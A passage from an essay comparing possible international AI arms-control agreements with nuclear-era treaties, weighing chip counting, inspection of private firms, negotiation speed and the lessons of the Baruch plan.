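The American government could offer to give up its atomic bombs because it owned them, but companies own the leading AI models, and inspectors would see their secrets. Private ownership complicates inspection more than it prevents it, because international inspectors have visited private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Companies can lobby against a treaty, though, and their models have many civilian uses.

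AI's civilian uses make interwar aviation a better parallel than nuclear weapons in one respect, because governments could not limit bombers without also monitoring the makers of airliners. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could have made mechanised armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, but this would obviously have harmed civilian life. A ban on advanced chips would do similar harm, so proposals for AI try to separate dangerous training from ordinary use, which is harder than counting hardware.

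AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The talks that produced the 1972 agreements took two and a half years, more than four times China's current lag of about seven months behind the United States. A treaty that named particular models or training methods would be out of date by the time the presidents signed it, so negotiators would need either to set broader limits or to create a body that could revise the limits.

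Zaidi and Dafoe point to a more basic difference. Once a state can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little, so China could keep a small arsenal for decades. Nobody has identified a level of AI capability beyond which more adds similarly little. If there is none, a country that accepts permanent second place gives up more than Japan did in 1922. Fearon's argument suggests that nuclear weapons may still protect such a country, at least until AI can find and destroy them.

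The danger was also easier to see in 1946, because everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. The case for fearing that we could lose control of AI rests mostly on experiments and theory, and a government that doubts the danger has less reason to tolerate inspectors.

Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, which seems to make AI easier to control by agreement than nuclear weapons were. American officials in the 1940s also expected a scarce material to hold back the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium and would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use what it had, but it found enough ore in Central Asia and eastern Europe. Advanced chip factories are much harder to build than uranium is to find, so this bottleneck should last longer, but an agreement that depended on it would weaken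 as Chinese production improved.

The history is thin evidence, because five agreements and a few failures are too few for statistics and most of them involve the same two superpowers. Governments also tend to sign treaties when they expect to be able to check them or don't much want the weapons. The good record of some signed treaties is therefore weak evidence of what would happen under one that was harder to check. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch episode is a single observation and that one large shock might have changed its outcome. They advise learning more from how the participants reasoned than from the result.

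Some of that reasoning should apply to AI despite the differences. A country that is behind has little reason to reveal its position first in return for a promise that its rival will act later, whether it is hiding uranium or a data centre. It will be more willing to accept limits when it expects to lose a race and the agreement makes it safer. The Biological Weapons Convention is a warning against relying on unverified promises about AI research, particularly since a small team is easier to hide than a weapons laboratory. It also seems wise to start with large objects that outsiders can count. An agreement under which both countries began counting chips on the same day would have better precedents than one in which China opened its laboratories first and America slowed down later.
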